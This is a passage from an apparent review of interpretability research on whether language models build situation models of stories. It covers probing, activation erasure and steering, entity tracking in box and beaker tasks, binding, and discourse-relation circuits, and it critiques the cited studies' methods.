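Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which erases one direction per category, based on the differences between the categories' average activations. Erasing only 45 directions this way reduced correct predictions to 65%, while erasing 45 random directions left them at 94%. Mean projection would also work in the example above, where the difference between the average activations for "open" and "shut" lies along (1, 1), so erasing that direction removes both copies of y.

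For the freezer story, a careful experiment would erase the door's state in this way, check that a *newly fitted* probe fails, and compare the effect with that of erasing random directions. The choice of layer also matters. On the bracket task, Jiang's probe for Pythia-160M worked best at layer 11, but erasing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Side effects and unnatural activations

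Shifting a model's activations can change its output simply by disrupting the model. Jung and colleagues used probes to find a direction for upcoming social events, which are changes in the relations between characters. To test whether this direction could alter the stories a model wrote, they shifted its activations along the direction at one layer while it wrote 100 stories. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a positive shift raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and a negative shift lowered it by 24.

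These pushes were 16 times as large as the standard deviation of the model's normal activations along that direction. The model would hardly ever produce such activations from text, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally writes. A push of the same size in a random direction also reduced the share of social events, though the probe's direction clearly had an additional effect. When Jung and colleagues doubled the strength, the effects grew, but 7 of the 100 stories pushed in the positive direction contained no events. In Gemma-4-31B, whose events the probes had predicted best, strong pushes in either direction reduced the share of social events, and much of the text became incoherent.

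Patching uses an activation that the model computed, but can still create an unnatural combination of activations. If researchers patch "open" into the "shut" story at layer 20, the model has already processed the later tokens through 20 layers as part of a story with a shut door.

An intervention may also change properties other than its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They broke two models' activations down into features using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Most features responded to only one property, but strengthening the feature most closely tied to a property often changed the other properties too.

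The score was the change in the intended property divided by the total change in the others, as measured by probes on the last layer. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. A score below 1 means the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. A shift towards "the freezer is open" might likewise make the whole story gloomier, or make any mention of water more likely. Researchers could check this by asking the model about things that should stay the same, such as whether the pantry is open and where Nadia went.

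A single probe can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

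### Readable before effective

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. In each of four kinds of task, a probe had to read a target variable from the model's activations. By step 1,000, the probes were already almost perfect in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.99.

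The models' own answers improved far more slowly. In the largest model, their AUC started at 0.52, close to guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

Xun then shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the right answer. The comparison was with random directions of the same size:

z = (e − μ)/σ,

where e is the average effect of the probe's direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random directions' effects. Of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, 43 had a z between −2 and 2, which is no clear effect. Four had a clearly negative effect, all within the first 2,000 steps. Only one had a clearly positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. If nothing were going on, about two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance,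 so the one positive result is weak evidence.

The study supports the claim that information can be readable long before a model answers well. It is much weaker evidence that the information later becomes *effective*, because shifting hardly ever worked, even at the end of training. The models may still have used the information along other directions, as Jiang's networks did. Stronger shifts made no difference at the strengths tested, which suggests that the problem was the direction of the shift, not its size. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

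Probes that are almost perfect after only 1,000 training steps may also be detecting something simple, such as a single word. A model has learned little by then, and these tasks were controlled contrasts in answer format.

### What narrativity features do

Liu and colleagues used erasure to study stories in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for parts of each model that respond to narrativity, or how story-like a text is. They defined narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: how much the text centres on characters who act, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid a world it creates.

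Three other language models rated 13,530 short passages, including fairy tales, memoirs, contracts and scientific abstracts. Liu and colleagues then selected every attention head, neuron and sparse autoencoder feature whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with these ratings. They selected 695 in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each model.

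They switched off the selected components while the models processed 394 other passages, which people had rated. Switching off the features raised prediction loss (the average surprisal of the next token) most for the most story-like passages. The correlation between a passage's narrativity and the rise in loss was between 0.83 and 0.86 in all three models, but close to zero when they switched off random features instead. Switching off neurons had a similar but often weaker effect, and switching off attention heads had little effect.

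The models' writing also changed. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about someone falling off a bike. Without the features tied most closely to characters, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience."

GPT-2 was too weak for the question-answering tests, so Liu and colleagues ran them only on the other two models. In one test, the models had to choose the right ending for a four-sentence story. In another, CosmosQA, they had to answer questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. The control, OpenBookQA, consisted of elementary science questions.

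| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Change without narrativity features | Change without random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings (English) | Gemma | 82.7% | −11.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Story endings (English) | Llama | 85.0% | −7.1 points | −0.7 points |
| CosmosQA | Gemma | 42.6% | −6.2 points | −3.4 points |
| CosmosQA | Llama | 81.2% | −2.0 points | −0.4 points |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma | 69.4% | −0.5 points | −3.1 points |
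| OpenBookQA | Llama | 86.9% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Gemma lost 6.2 points on CosmosQA when the researchers switched off the targeted features, but it lost more than half as much when they switched off random ones. The story-ending results are stronger, though in Llama they didn't carry over to Russian, Chinese or Hindi.

But Nadia's story is equally story-like whether she leaves the freezer open or shut, so a feature that measured only narrativity would respond the same way to both versions. Some of the selected features seem even more superficial. One Gemma feature's activation had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, and an automatic description of the feature was "punctuation and sentence endings".

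The drop on story endings also has a simpler explanation than a damaged situation model. In this test, the model's choice is the ending with the higher average log probability per token. Switching off the features makes story-like text harder to predict in general, which could make the two endings harder to tell apart by this measure even if the model still represented what had happened. This objection applies less to CosmosQA, where the model only has to choose a letter, but the effect there exceeded the random control by only 2.8 points in Gemma and 1.6 in Llama.

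Minimal pairs would give a clearer answer. If the features carry a situation model, switching them off should make it harder for the model to tell that an open freezer explains the water and a shut one doesn't. If they carry only a sense of what stories sound like, switching them off should make the model's writing less story-like, but the model should still attribute the water to the freezer only when Nadia has left it open.

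## Do models keep track of people and things as a story changes?

A reader who learns that a neighbour has shut Nadia's freezer has to update their picture of the door and leave the rest of the situation as it was. Researchers call this entity tracking, which means knowing the current state and location of each person and thing after the changes a text describes. Most experiments on it use simulated worlds of beakers or boxes instead of stories.

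### Beakers and text adventures

Li and colleagues looked for such states in BART and T5. Each of their Alchemy texts gives the starting amounts of coloured liquid in seven beakers, followed by a series of instructions to drain, pour or mix them. If the first beaker holds one unit of green and the third holds three of red, pouring the third into the first and mixing leaves four units of brown in the first and nothing in the third. Their other texts came from TextWorld, a text adventure game.

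BART and T5 each have an encoder, which processes the whole text in both directions before the model writes anything. So the activations at "the first beaker has 1 green", unlike those in a decoder, can reflect what happens to that beaker later. The Alchemy probe was trained to predict a beaker's final contents from the activations for its opening description.

| Method of prediction | Beakers fully right (Alchemy) | Things fully right (TextWorld) |
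|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Always giving the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The probe recovered the whole situation, with every beaker right, for only 14.3% of the Alchemy texts. In TextWorld it did so for 53.8%.

A beaker's final state was easiest to read from the colour word in its own description, and descriptions of other beakers were almost useless. In TextWorld, however, a probe that read the mentions of the wrong object, such as "old key" for the state of a chest, did only one to three points worse.

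Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They took two texts with the same opening, but the first beaker was drained in text A and the second beaker in text B. They then replaced text A's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from text B. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the edit, 75% of the instructions T5 wrote next were compatible with both being empty, compared with 38% for text A and 29% for text B without the edit.

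In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) examined the Alchemy results case by case. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the final states were the same as the initial ones. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, often because of an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker", which is enough on its own to determine the answer. That makes 87.6% of the cases trivial. The probe got 86.8% of these right, but only 3.1% of the rest.

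They had similar objections to the other two results. Many facts in TextWorld never vary, so always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. The edited beakers had always been drained, so the edit may only have carried over the effect of the word "drain".

This removes most of the support for Li and colleagues' conclusion, though it doesn't show that the models failed to track the beakers. The difficult cases also required adding up units and knowing that red and green make brown. The Alchemy probe covered only the opening descriptions, so it would have missed a final state stored at a later word. Kim and Schuster left open whether the problem lay in the models or the set-up.

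### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains", and its answer counts only if it names exactly the right objects. The objects are everyday things like books and bells, placed at random, so knowing where people usually keep them doesn't help. No operation simply empties a box. Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box, because if there were none, the model only has to copy the box's contents from the initial list.

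GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's initial contents. The most capable GPT-3.5 model did much better, and still gave exactly the right contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. GPT-4 did better still. All the GPT-3.5 models beat the GPT-3 models, including one that had not been trained on human feedback. They had all been trained on large amounts of code, which may explain the difference. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), a follow-up with open models, supported this explanation. Programmers often change the values of variables, so predicting code may reward a model for keeping track of them.

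A small model, T5, can also learn the task. After training on examples, it was almost perfect on new ones in the same format. A copy trained from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty, so T5's earlier training on ordinary text must have helped.

### Which thing goes with which

Before a model can track changes, it has to represent which object is in which box. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts about where people live, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each activation:

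Alice: f(Alice) + e₁    France: g(France) + a₁

Bob: f(Bob) + e₂    Thailand: g(Thailand) + a₂

Here f and g represent the words themselves, and e and a are vectors that mark whether a word belongs to the first or second pair. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model looks for the country whose vector marks the same pair as Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the countries' tags in LLaMA-30B by adding a₂ − a₁ to the activation for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand. Before the swap, the model gave the right city at least 99% of the time. Afterwards, it gave that same city at most 3% of the time, as expected if Alice was now paired with Thailand. Swapping the people's tags as well restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

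They found such tags in every sufficiently large model of two families, though one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

This retrieval step is the lookback that Prakash and colleagues proposed in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The tags it follows seem to record order, such as "third object mentioned". This positional signal works less well in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found it reliable near the beginning and end of a text but blurred in the middle. The models compensated with two sharper signals, a lexical one that uses the word paired with the answer and a reflexive one that points to the answer itself.

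To follow a story, a model must also represent who did what to whom. "Nadia fed the dog" and "The dog fed Nadia" contain the same words, but Nadia and the dog swap what linguists call thematic roles. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for these roles in four models' representations of single sentences. They found little evidence of them in any subset of the hidden units, the individual numbers that make up an activation. Some attention heads did capture the roles reliably, whatever the sentence's grammar. They concluded that models can extract thematic roles, but that these roles influence models' representations of sentences less than they influence people's.

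If roles are easier to find in attention than in activations, a researcher who probes only one vector per sentence could easily underestimate what a model can infer.

### When does the model work out what is in a box?

The binding studies used situations that stay the same. Tang and colleagues studied what happens inside models when the contents of boxes change.

In one of their texts, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Four more boxes hold one object each. Three instructions follow: put the watch into Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2, and move the apple to Box 1. The text ends at "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it.

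The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A model could keep a running record of all seven boxes and read off Box 1 at the end. It could also work out the contents of Box 1 only after the words "Box 1 contains the" make clear which box matters.

To decide between these, Tang and colleagues fitted three sets of linear probes to the activation at the final "the", each with one probe for each of the 100 possible objects. The accuracies below are for CodeLlama-13B and count only objects that the text mentions, because most of the 100 are absent.

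| Probes | Question | Right answer for the clock | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is the object in, if any? | Box 2 | Below 0.3 in every layer | About 0.12 |
| Local | Is it in the box the text asks about? | No | Up to nearly 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Mention | Does the text mention it? | Yes | High | About 0.5 |

So at the end of the text, the activation contains a lot of information about Box 1 and which objects the text has mentioned, but little about where the other objects are. The result for Llama-3.1-70B was similar.

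The local probes' score of 0.9 overstates how well they did. They found only 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. They also read the activation that the model is about to use to produce its answer, so some success was to be expected.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the model works through the changes one at a time from layer to layer. If it did, an early layer at "the" should contain Box 1's first state (peach), a later one its second (peach and watch) and a still later one its third (peach, watch and apple). But the accuracy of reading the earlier states peaked in about the same layers as for the final state, at a lower level. The model seems to gather everything relevant to Box 1 in parallel.

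### Putting in and taking out

Take first the simple case of a peach in Box 1 and the instruction "Put the watch into Box 1". Tang and colleagues used path patching, which changes the output of chosen attention heads, to trace how CodeLlama gets from there to "watch":

1. At the "1" in the instruction, heads in early layers attend to the instruction and store the watch's place in the order of objects.
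2. At the "1" in "Box 1 contains the", heads in middle layers attend to the earlier "1" and copy that information.
3. At "the", other middle-layer heads pick it up from the "1" just before.
4. Also at "the", heads in late layers use it to find the word "watch" and raise its probability.

The model finds the peach in the same way, starting from the sentence that first places it in Box 1. The two searches use mostly different heads for the first two steps but pass on the order information in the same form.

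This is a lookback for each object, and the model never needs a list of what is in the box. CodeLlama's answers fit that description. In texts with one such instruction, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named either what had been in the box from the start or what the instruction had added, and rarely both.

The model handles removal differently. Suppose Box 2 holds the clock and the jar, and the text continues "Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 2 contains the". The model has to produce "clock" and avoid "jar". It apparently adds a tag to the activation at "jar" in the instruction, and the tag later makes "jar" a less likely answer. Tang and colleagues call this suppression global because it applies whichever box comes up next.

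Adding a removal instruction to a text made most objects more likely as answers, but the removed object gained much less and so fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the instruction concerned a different box from the one in the question.

They also fitted probes that classified each object as present in a box, removed from it or never there. In the early layers, these probes could detect a removal at both "jar" and the box number, and somewhat better at the number. Erasing the tag at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the model relied on the cruder tag at "jar", even though it also encoded the more useful information that the jar had been removed from Box 2 in particular.

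This shortcut does no harm in the original box task, because the task has only one of each object. Tang and colleagues used the shortcut to predict three kinds of failure and wrote 300 texts for each. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | The model should say | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84% | 49% |
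| There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and another pill in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | The jar and the pill | 56% | 27% |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Two instructions take the peach out of its box and then put it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The apple and the peach | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in the best single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of failures in the first two situations. In the third, it brought the object back in 24% of failures for CodeLlama and 50% for Llama.

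The pills are the best test. The hat instruction makes no sense as written, and a person might well assume that the writer meant Box 3. The two models differ on the peach case. Llama, the larger one, hardly ever failed it, so it must have some way of letting a later instruction override an earlier one, which a simple global tag doesn't explain.

The pill problem could easily come up in a story. If Nadia throws away the ice cream in the kitchen freezer, a model with a global tag may also lose track of the ice cream in the garage.

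### Could the record be spread across the text?

The global probes read one activation at a time, but a model could store each box's contents at the last mention of that box. Together, those activations would be a good running record, but a probe at the final "the" would miss most of it.

Tang and colleagues also tried the remaining words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, where a running summary should already be available if the model keeps one. They report that "the" gave the best results.

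They also tested directly for a spread-out record. After "Put the watch into Box 1", a probe on the "1" should find both the peach and the watch there. The probes for CodeLlama were 88% accurate on this test, but they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. For Llama, the figures were 85%, 51% and 15%. In a third test, they looked for removals that had built up over several sentences. Probes on a later box number did about as well as guessing, although they could detect the removal described in their own sentence.

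These checks make a running record less likely, but Tang and colleagues ran the second one only on the last layer, because the probes at "the" had worked best there. The tags for single operations were clearest around layers 5 to 10. If a box's current contents were also readable in those layers but no longer readable by the last one, this test would have missed them. Repeating it on every layer would settle the matter with fairly little extra work.

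A second reservation is that the probing experiments gave the models only the text, without instructions or examples, and Llama performed much worse that way. It gave the exact contents of a box in 26% to 56% of cases, depending on the number of operations, compared with 57% to 91% when it was given two worked examples. Tracking the boxes is of little use to a model when nothing in the text indicates that questions about them will follow, and a model that has seen examples might process the text differently. Tang and colleagues found that examples changed some effects of removal in some models.

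The information the probes did find is spread across the text as a record of individual changes, such as the watch going into Box 1 or the jar coming out of Box 2. Working out what Box 2 contains still requires combining these changes. The record goes beyond the wording, since it links each object to a box and to what happened to the object. But it contains only what each sentence says, so it is closer to what van Dijk and Kintsch called the textbase than to a situation model.

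### Relations stated in separate sentences

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relations that followed from them, such as who Carol's grandmother was. The tests covered 14 settings, including family relations, ages and biological interactions. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer correctly, even when the names were random strings of letters.

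A model could infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as soon as it reaches "Carol", or only when asked how they are related. To test this, Qin and colleagues used a second text, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the end of this text, up to and including "Carol", into the first text. If the model had already inferred how Carol was related to Alice, it should now treat them as sisters. In most settings it still treated Carol as the granddaughter, so the copied activations contained only Carol's link to Beth, and the model had stored the two links separately and combined them when asked.

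However, for some questions, mostly about family trees, the answers shifted towards the second text and occasionally matched it, so models do sometimes combine relations ahead of time. Qin and colleagues could not explain why this happens for some questions and not others.

The links also don't depend on the names. When the researchers replaced the activation for Beth with one for Eve, who was Daisy's daughter in another family, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and no longer linked her to Daisy. This suggests that the model represents the family's structure separately from the people in it, which is more than remembering the wording. Readers' situation models presumably need something similar.

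Another edit shows that the model's stored facts about a family are only loosely connected. Qin and colleagues changed a small part of what the model stored about the name "Alice". The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other. A person could also hold contradictory beliefs, but a single stored picture of the family would have led to consistent answers in both directions.

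### Why good answers don't settle the matter

Descriptions of numbered boxes differ greatly from stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead uses short narratives about someone tidying a room.

In one story, from the fourth of five levels of complexity, Anna puts a postcard in a box and then sees a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box with the postcard.

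The question is where one of the three objects ended up. The first level has one object and one place, and the fifth has four objects and four places.

They also tested people, which the earlier studies hadn't done. Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth, the hardest given to people, when they had to recall the place themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. These figures leave out the few participants who scored below 50% on a task. Harder stories were also longer, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of things to keep track of.

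Drożdż and Heilbron tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, one of which took the object from the right place. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier work with the box task had found robust tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level, including when they had to name the place themselves.

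Accuracy changed by no more than three points when the object in the story was a made-up "kel" or a volcano instead of a key, so the models weren't relying on where people usually keep keys.

The result for the small models is less secure than the one for the large models. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentions. In one, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the model has to prefer "picked up the photo from the bag" to "picked up the photo from the drawer". A model could get this right simply by favouring places already mentioned. That can't explain the large models' success at naming the place.

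The comparison with people also needs care, because a model can attend to every word of the story while it answers, whereas the participants had to remember it. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread it. The fall from 87% to 65% is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to remember several objects after one reading than of whether people can follow such a story.

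Models can give near-perfect answers without keeping a running record, so these results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that they don't keep one. Drożdż and Heilbron tested what models answer once a question has named the object, while Tang and colleagues tested what the activations contain before or just after the question makes clear what matters. A model that works out an answer only when asked can get every question right. Even the test with two continuations gives it a cue, because "Later, Dora picked up the photo from the" names the object before the place.

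The stories also suit this strategy. In all the published examples with a direct question, the model can answer by finding the last sentence that moves or places the object and taking the place it ends up in. Anna's scarf goes to the drawer, and nothing that happens to the postcard or the watch changes that. The model needs to look back only once, however long the story is, which may be why the large models did no worse on more complex stories. The box task is harder partly because the model has to say what a box contains, which means finding several objects from different sentences and leaving out any that have been removed.

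Neither experiment includes a change that would require a model to work out an intermediate state. Suppose a story says that Anna puts the postcard in a bag, and then that she empties the bag into a suitcase. The last sentence doesn't mention the postcard, so to know where it is, a reader must already have worked out what was in the bag, or must work it out afterwards in the right order. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models could avoid tracking states step by step because every operation named the objects it moved. They point out that small networks trained on series of reorderings do combine the steps from layer to layer.

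Kim and Schuster also tested models with instructions like "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". GPT-3.5 beat their random baseline when few operations had affected a box, but its accuracy soon fell towards that baseline as the number grew. GPT-4 did considerably better, but it also got worse with more operations. T5, which had been almost perfect after training on the ordinary task, made mistakes here, nearly all of them on examples where the answer depended on what a box contained at the time of the move.

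## Do models link causes to effects across clauses?

A model could track every object in a story without representing why anything happened. To represent causes, it must also relate events to each other, and researchers who look for this may be testing any of three things.

A model can be tested for three kinds of causal knowledge. The first is whether some causal relation holds between two clauses, rather than a contrast or a mere sequence. The second is which event caused which, including the direction of the link and the right cause among several earlier events. The third is the story's whole causal network, with every link in place and no false ones.

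The whole network is much harder to recover than a single link. Suppose a probe classifies any pair of events correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A story with four events has six pairs, so the probe would get the whole network right 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Fletcher and Bloom's donkey story has 171 pairs, so the probe would get that network right about once in 67 million attempts.

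### What kind of relation?

Most of the research concerns the first level. Eichin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 224,281 pairs of passages in 13 languages. They used a probe on the models' attention scores to classify each pair under one of 17 relations, such as causal, temporal or adversative (a contrast).

The probe on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters was 49.1% accurate, and the best probe, on Aya-23-35B, reached about 58%. A classifier trained on the texts of all the languages together scored 47.9%, but training a separate classifier for each dataset raised accuracy by 17.8 points, above any of the probes. So the attention scores carry information about how two passages relate, though a good classifier can get at least as much from the text.

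Some of this information is shared between languages. A probe trained only on English examples was 49% accurate on Spanish and 48% on Portuguese. Accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. Contrasts were among the easiest relations to detect and explanations among the hardest.

This kind of probe has two gaps when applied to Nadia's story. Annotators had already marked every pair of events as related in some way, so the probe never had to distinguish related events from unrelated ones. It also has a single "causal" label, which doesn't show whether the cause or the effect comes first. Given the open freezer and the wet floor, the probe could at best label the relation causal, and it couldn't identify the freezer rather than the dog as the cause.

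Some pairs also contain a connective such as "because", which gives away much of the answer. Eichin and colleagues suspect this is one reason a probe trained only on Thai did unusually well, since the Thai dataset includes only relations marked by a connective.

### "So" and "yet"

In July 2026, Bhattacharyya and Wein looked more closely at two relations, causation and antithesis. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team". LLaMA did well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 without examples. Mistral scored 0.80.

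Whether the answer is "able" depends on both the connective ("so" or "yet") and whether the first clause describes a good or bad action. The researchers also added versions with "not", which reverses the first clause. A good action counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, "not" as −1, "so" as +1 and "yet" as −1. The answer is "able" if the product of these values is +1. For example, "She did not break rules, so" gives (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1.

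A model that follows this rule has to classify breaking rules as bad, but it doesn't have to connect breaking rules to joining a team. It would give the same answer if the sentence ended with learning to swim instead of joining a team.

The researchers fitted separate logistic probes to each of LLaMA's 1,024 attention heads, at the connective ("so" or "yet") and at the last token of the prompt. The probes were trained to predict the model's own answer, whether the verb was positive or negative, or whether the first clause as a whole was positive or negative. None was trained to predict the relation between the clauses. At the connective, probes on two heads in layer 3 predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, and the next best results came from layers 8 to 16. At the last token, probes on several heads in layers 13 and 14 came close to 100% accuracy.

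With so many heads, some would do well by chance. If each probe had 30 independent test items, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would typically get about 24 right, or 80%. The near-perfect heads are well above that, but the study also counts heads in layers 6 and 7 that only exceeded 50%, which is weak evidence.

The two probe positions are a bigger problem. A probe at "so" can detect only the model's prediction of the second clause, which the model hasn't processed yet. A probe at the last token may simply detect the answer the model is about to give.

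Activation patching gave similar results. Copying the activation at "yet" into a sentence with "so" changed LLaMA's answer when done in early to middle layers, while patching the last token changed it from about layer 15. This suggests that the model represents the meaning of the connective early, combines it with the rest of the sentence in the middle layers and then passes the result on. Some layers also favoured one answer whatever the sentence, with layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 pushing towards "unable" and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly towards "able".

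The researchers then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000. Prompts with and without worked examples shared only 51% of these connections, and only 34% when the sentences had negative verbs. When the prompt format stayed the same, sentences with positive and negative verbs shared 61% to 79%. So the prompt format affected which connections were important more than the kind of verb did.

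Every sentence in the study contains a connective, and the main patching experiment swaps one connective for the other, so the study can't separate a causal relation from the word that marks it. Earlier work cited in *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) suggests that this distinction matters, since language models reasoned better about how two passages relate when the text included an explicit connective.

### Discursive circuits

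In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) searched for the parts of a model that handle 13 such relations. They call the connections that matter for a relation its circuit.

The task keeps the first clause the same and changes the connective. The model is given two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". It should choose the first after "Bob is hungry so" and the second after "Bob is hungry but". The original clauses come from real annotated texts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings. One of the researchers checked 40 examples and found them all valid. The full set has 27,754 instances from four collections, which use three different schemes for classifying relations.

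To find a circuit, they needed to know how much each connection contributes to the model's choice. Patching them one at a time would take too long, so they used an approximation:

g(e) ≈ (z_original − z_swapped) · ∇L.

Here z is the activation that the connection e carries in each run, and ∇L measures how sensitive the model's preference is to the input at the connection's receiving end. Two forward passes per example, plus one backward pass to compute the sensitivities, give estimates for all the connections at once. This made the search about a thousand times faster.

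They tested a circuit by copying only its connections from the original run into the run with the swapped connective. Faithfulness is the patched model's preference for the original ending divided by the full model's. If the preference for "he goes to the canteen" is 4 units in the full model and 3.6 in the patched one, faithfulness is 90%.

For most relations, circuits with about 0.2% of the connections in GPT-2 medium reached around 90%. Random circuits of the same size achieved almost nothing. A circuit for a different task, completing "Mary gave a beer to" with the right name, levelled off at about 50%, so roughly half of the effect may come from connections that have little to do with relations between clauses.

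The circuits also worked across annotation schemes. Miao and Kan tested the circuits from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated news text, on the other three collections. With about 200 connections, these circuits did nearly as well as circuits found on each collection. The hardest collection was chat between players of a board game, where faithfulness was only 50% after 100 connections.

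Results were weaker for the two causal relations, "reason" (marked by "because") and "result" (marked by "so"). For other relations, a circuit for one specific relation usually did better than a merged circuit for a broader family, but it did no better for these two, apparently because they were difficult for the model.

The circuits for different relations also overlapped substantially. Any two shared between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections, and the size of the overlap didn't predict how well one circuit worked for the other's relation. So a circuit for "reason" isn't specific to causes, and much of it may just read the connective and compare two printed options.

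This study touches on the second level. "Bob is hungry because" should be followed by a cause, and "Bob is hungry so" by an effect. A model therefore has to distinguish the two directions when one connective replaces the other. But the connective states the direction, and the circuits come from averaging over swaps that also include other connectives, such as "however". Miao and Kan also first trained GPT-2 on half of the treebank examples, after which it was about 80% accurate, so the circuits may partly be a product of that training.

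### A Winograd pair without a causal marker

An earlier experiment avoided connectives that give the answer away. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used Winograd sentences, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. These come in pairs that differ in one word or phrase, which changes who a pronoun refers to:

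Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.

Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

"He" refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second. The grammar doesn't determine this. A reader has to know that someone who tries to call may succeed or fail, and that the person being called may or may not be available. Yamakoshi and colleagues see this unstated knowledge as a small situation model.

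They tested masked language models, which predict what fills a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. They replaced the pronoun with a gap and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George". The best open model, the largest version of ALBERT, shifted its preference in the right direction in 81.5% of 200 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But it chose the right name in both sentences in only 31.5% of pairs. GPT-4 did so in 51% of pairs, or 67% when it reasoned step by step first, and people did so in 94%.

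The researchers then traced how the last word influences the choice of name. At one layer and one token, they replaced ALBERT's activation with the one from the other sentence, and measured

log E = log [P(Paul)/P(George)] before − log [P(Paul)/P(George)] after,

for the sentence where Paul is correct. A large positive value means that the activation there was helping the model choose Paul. They mostly used the 58 pairs in which ALBERT was fully right, both here and in the grammatical control described below.

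Swapping the activation at "successful" had a strong effect in the first layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. By then, the information was spreading to other positions. Swaps had an effect from layer 6 at the masked pronoun, from layer 7 at other words and from layer 9 at the two names.

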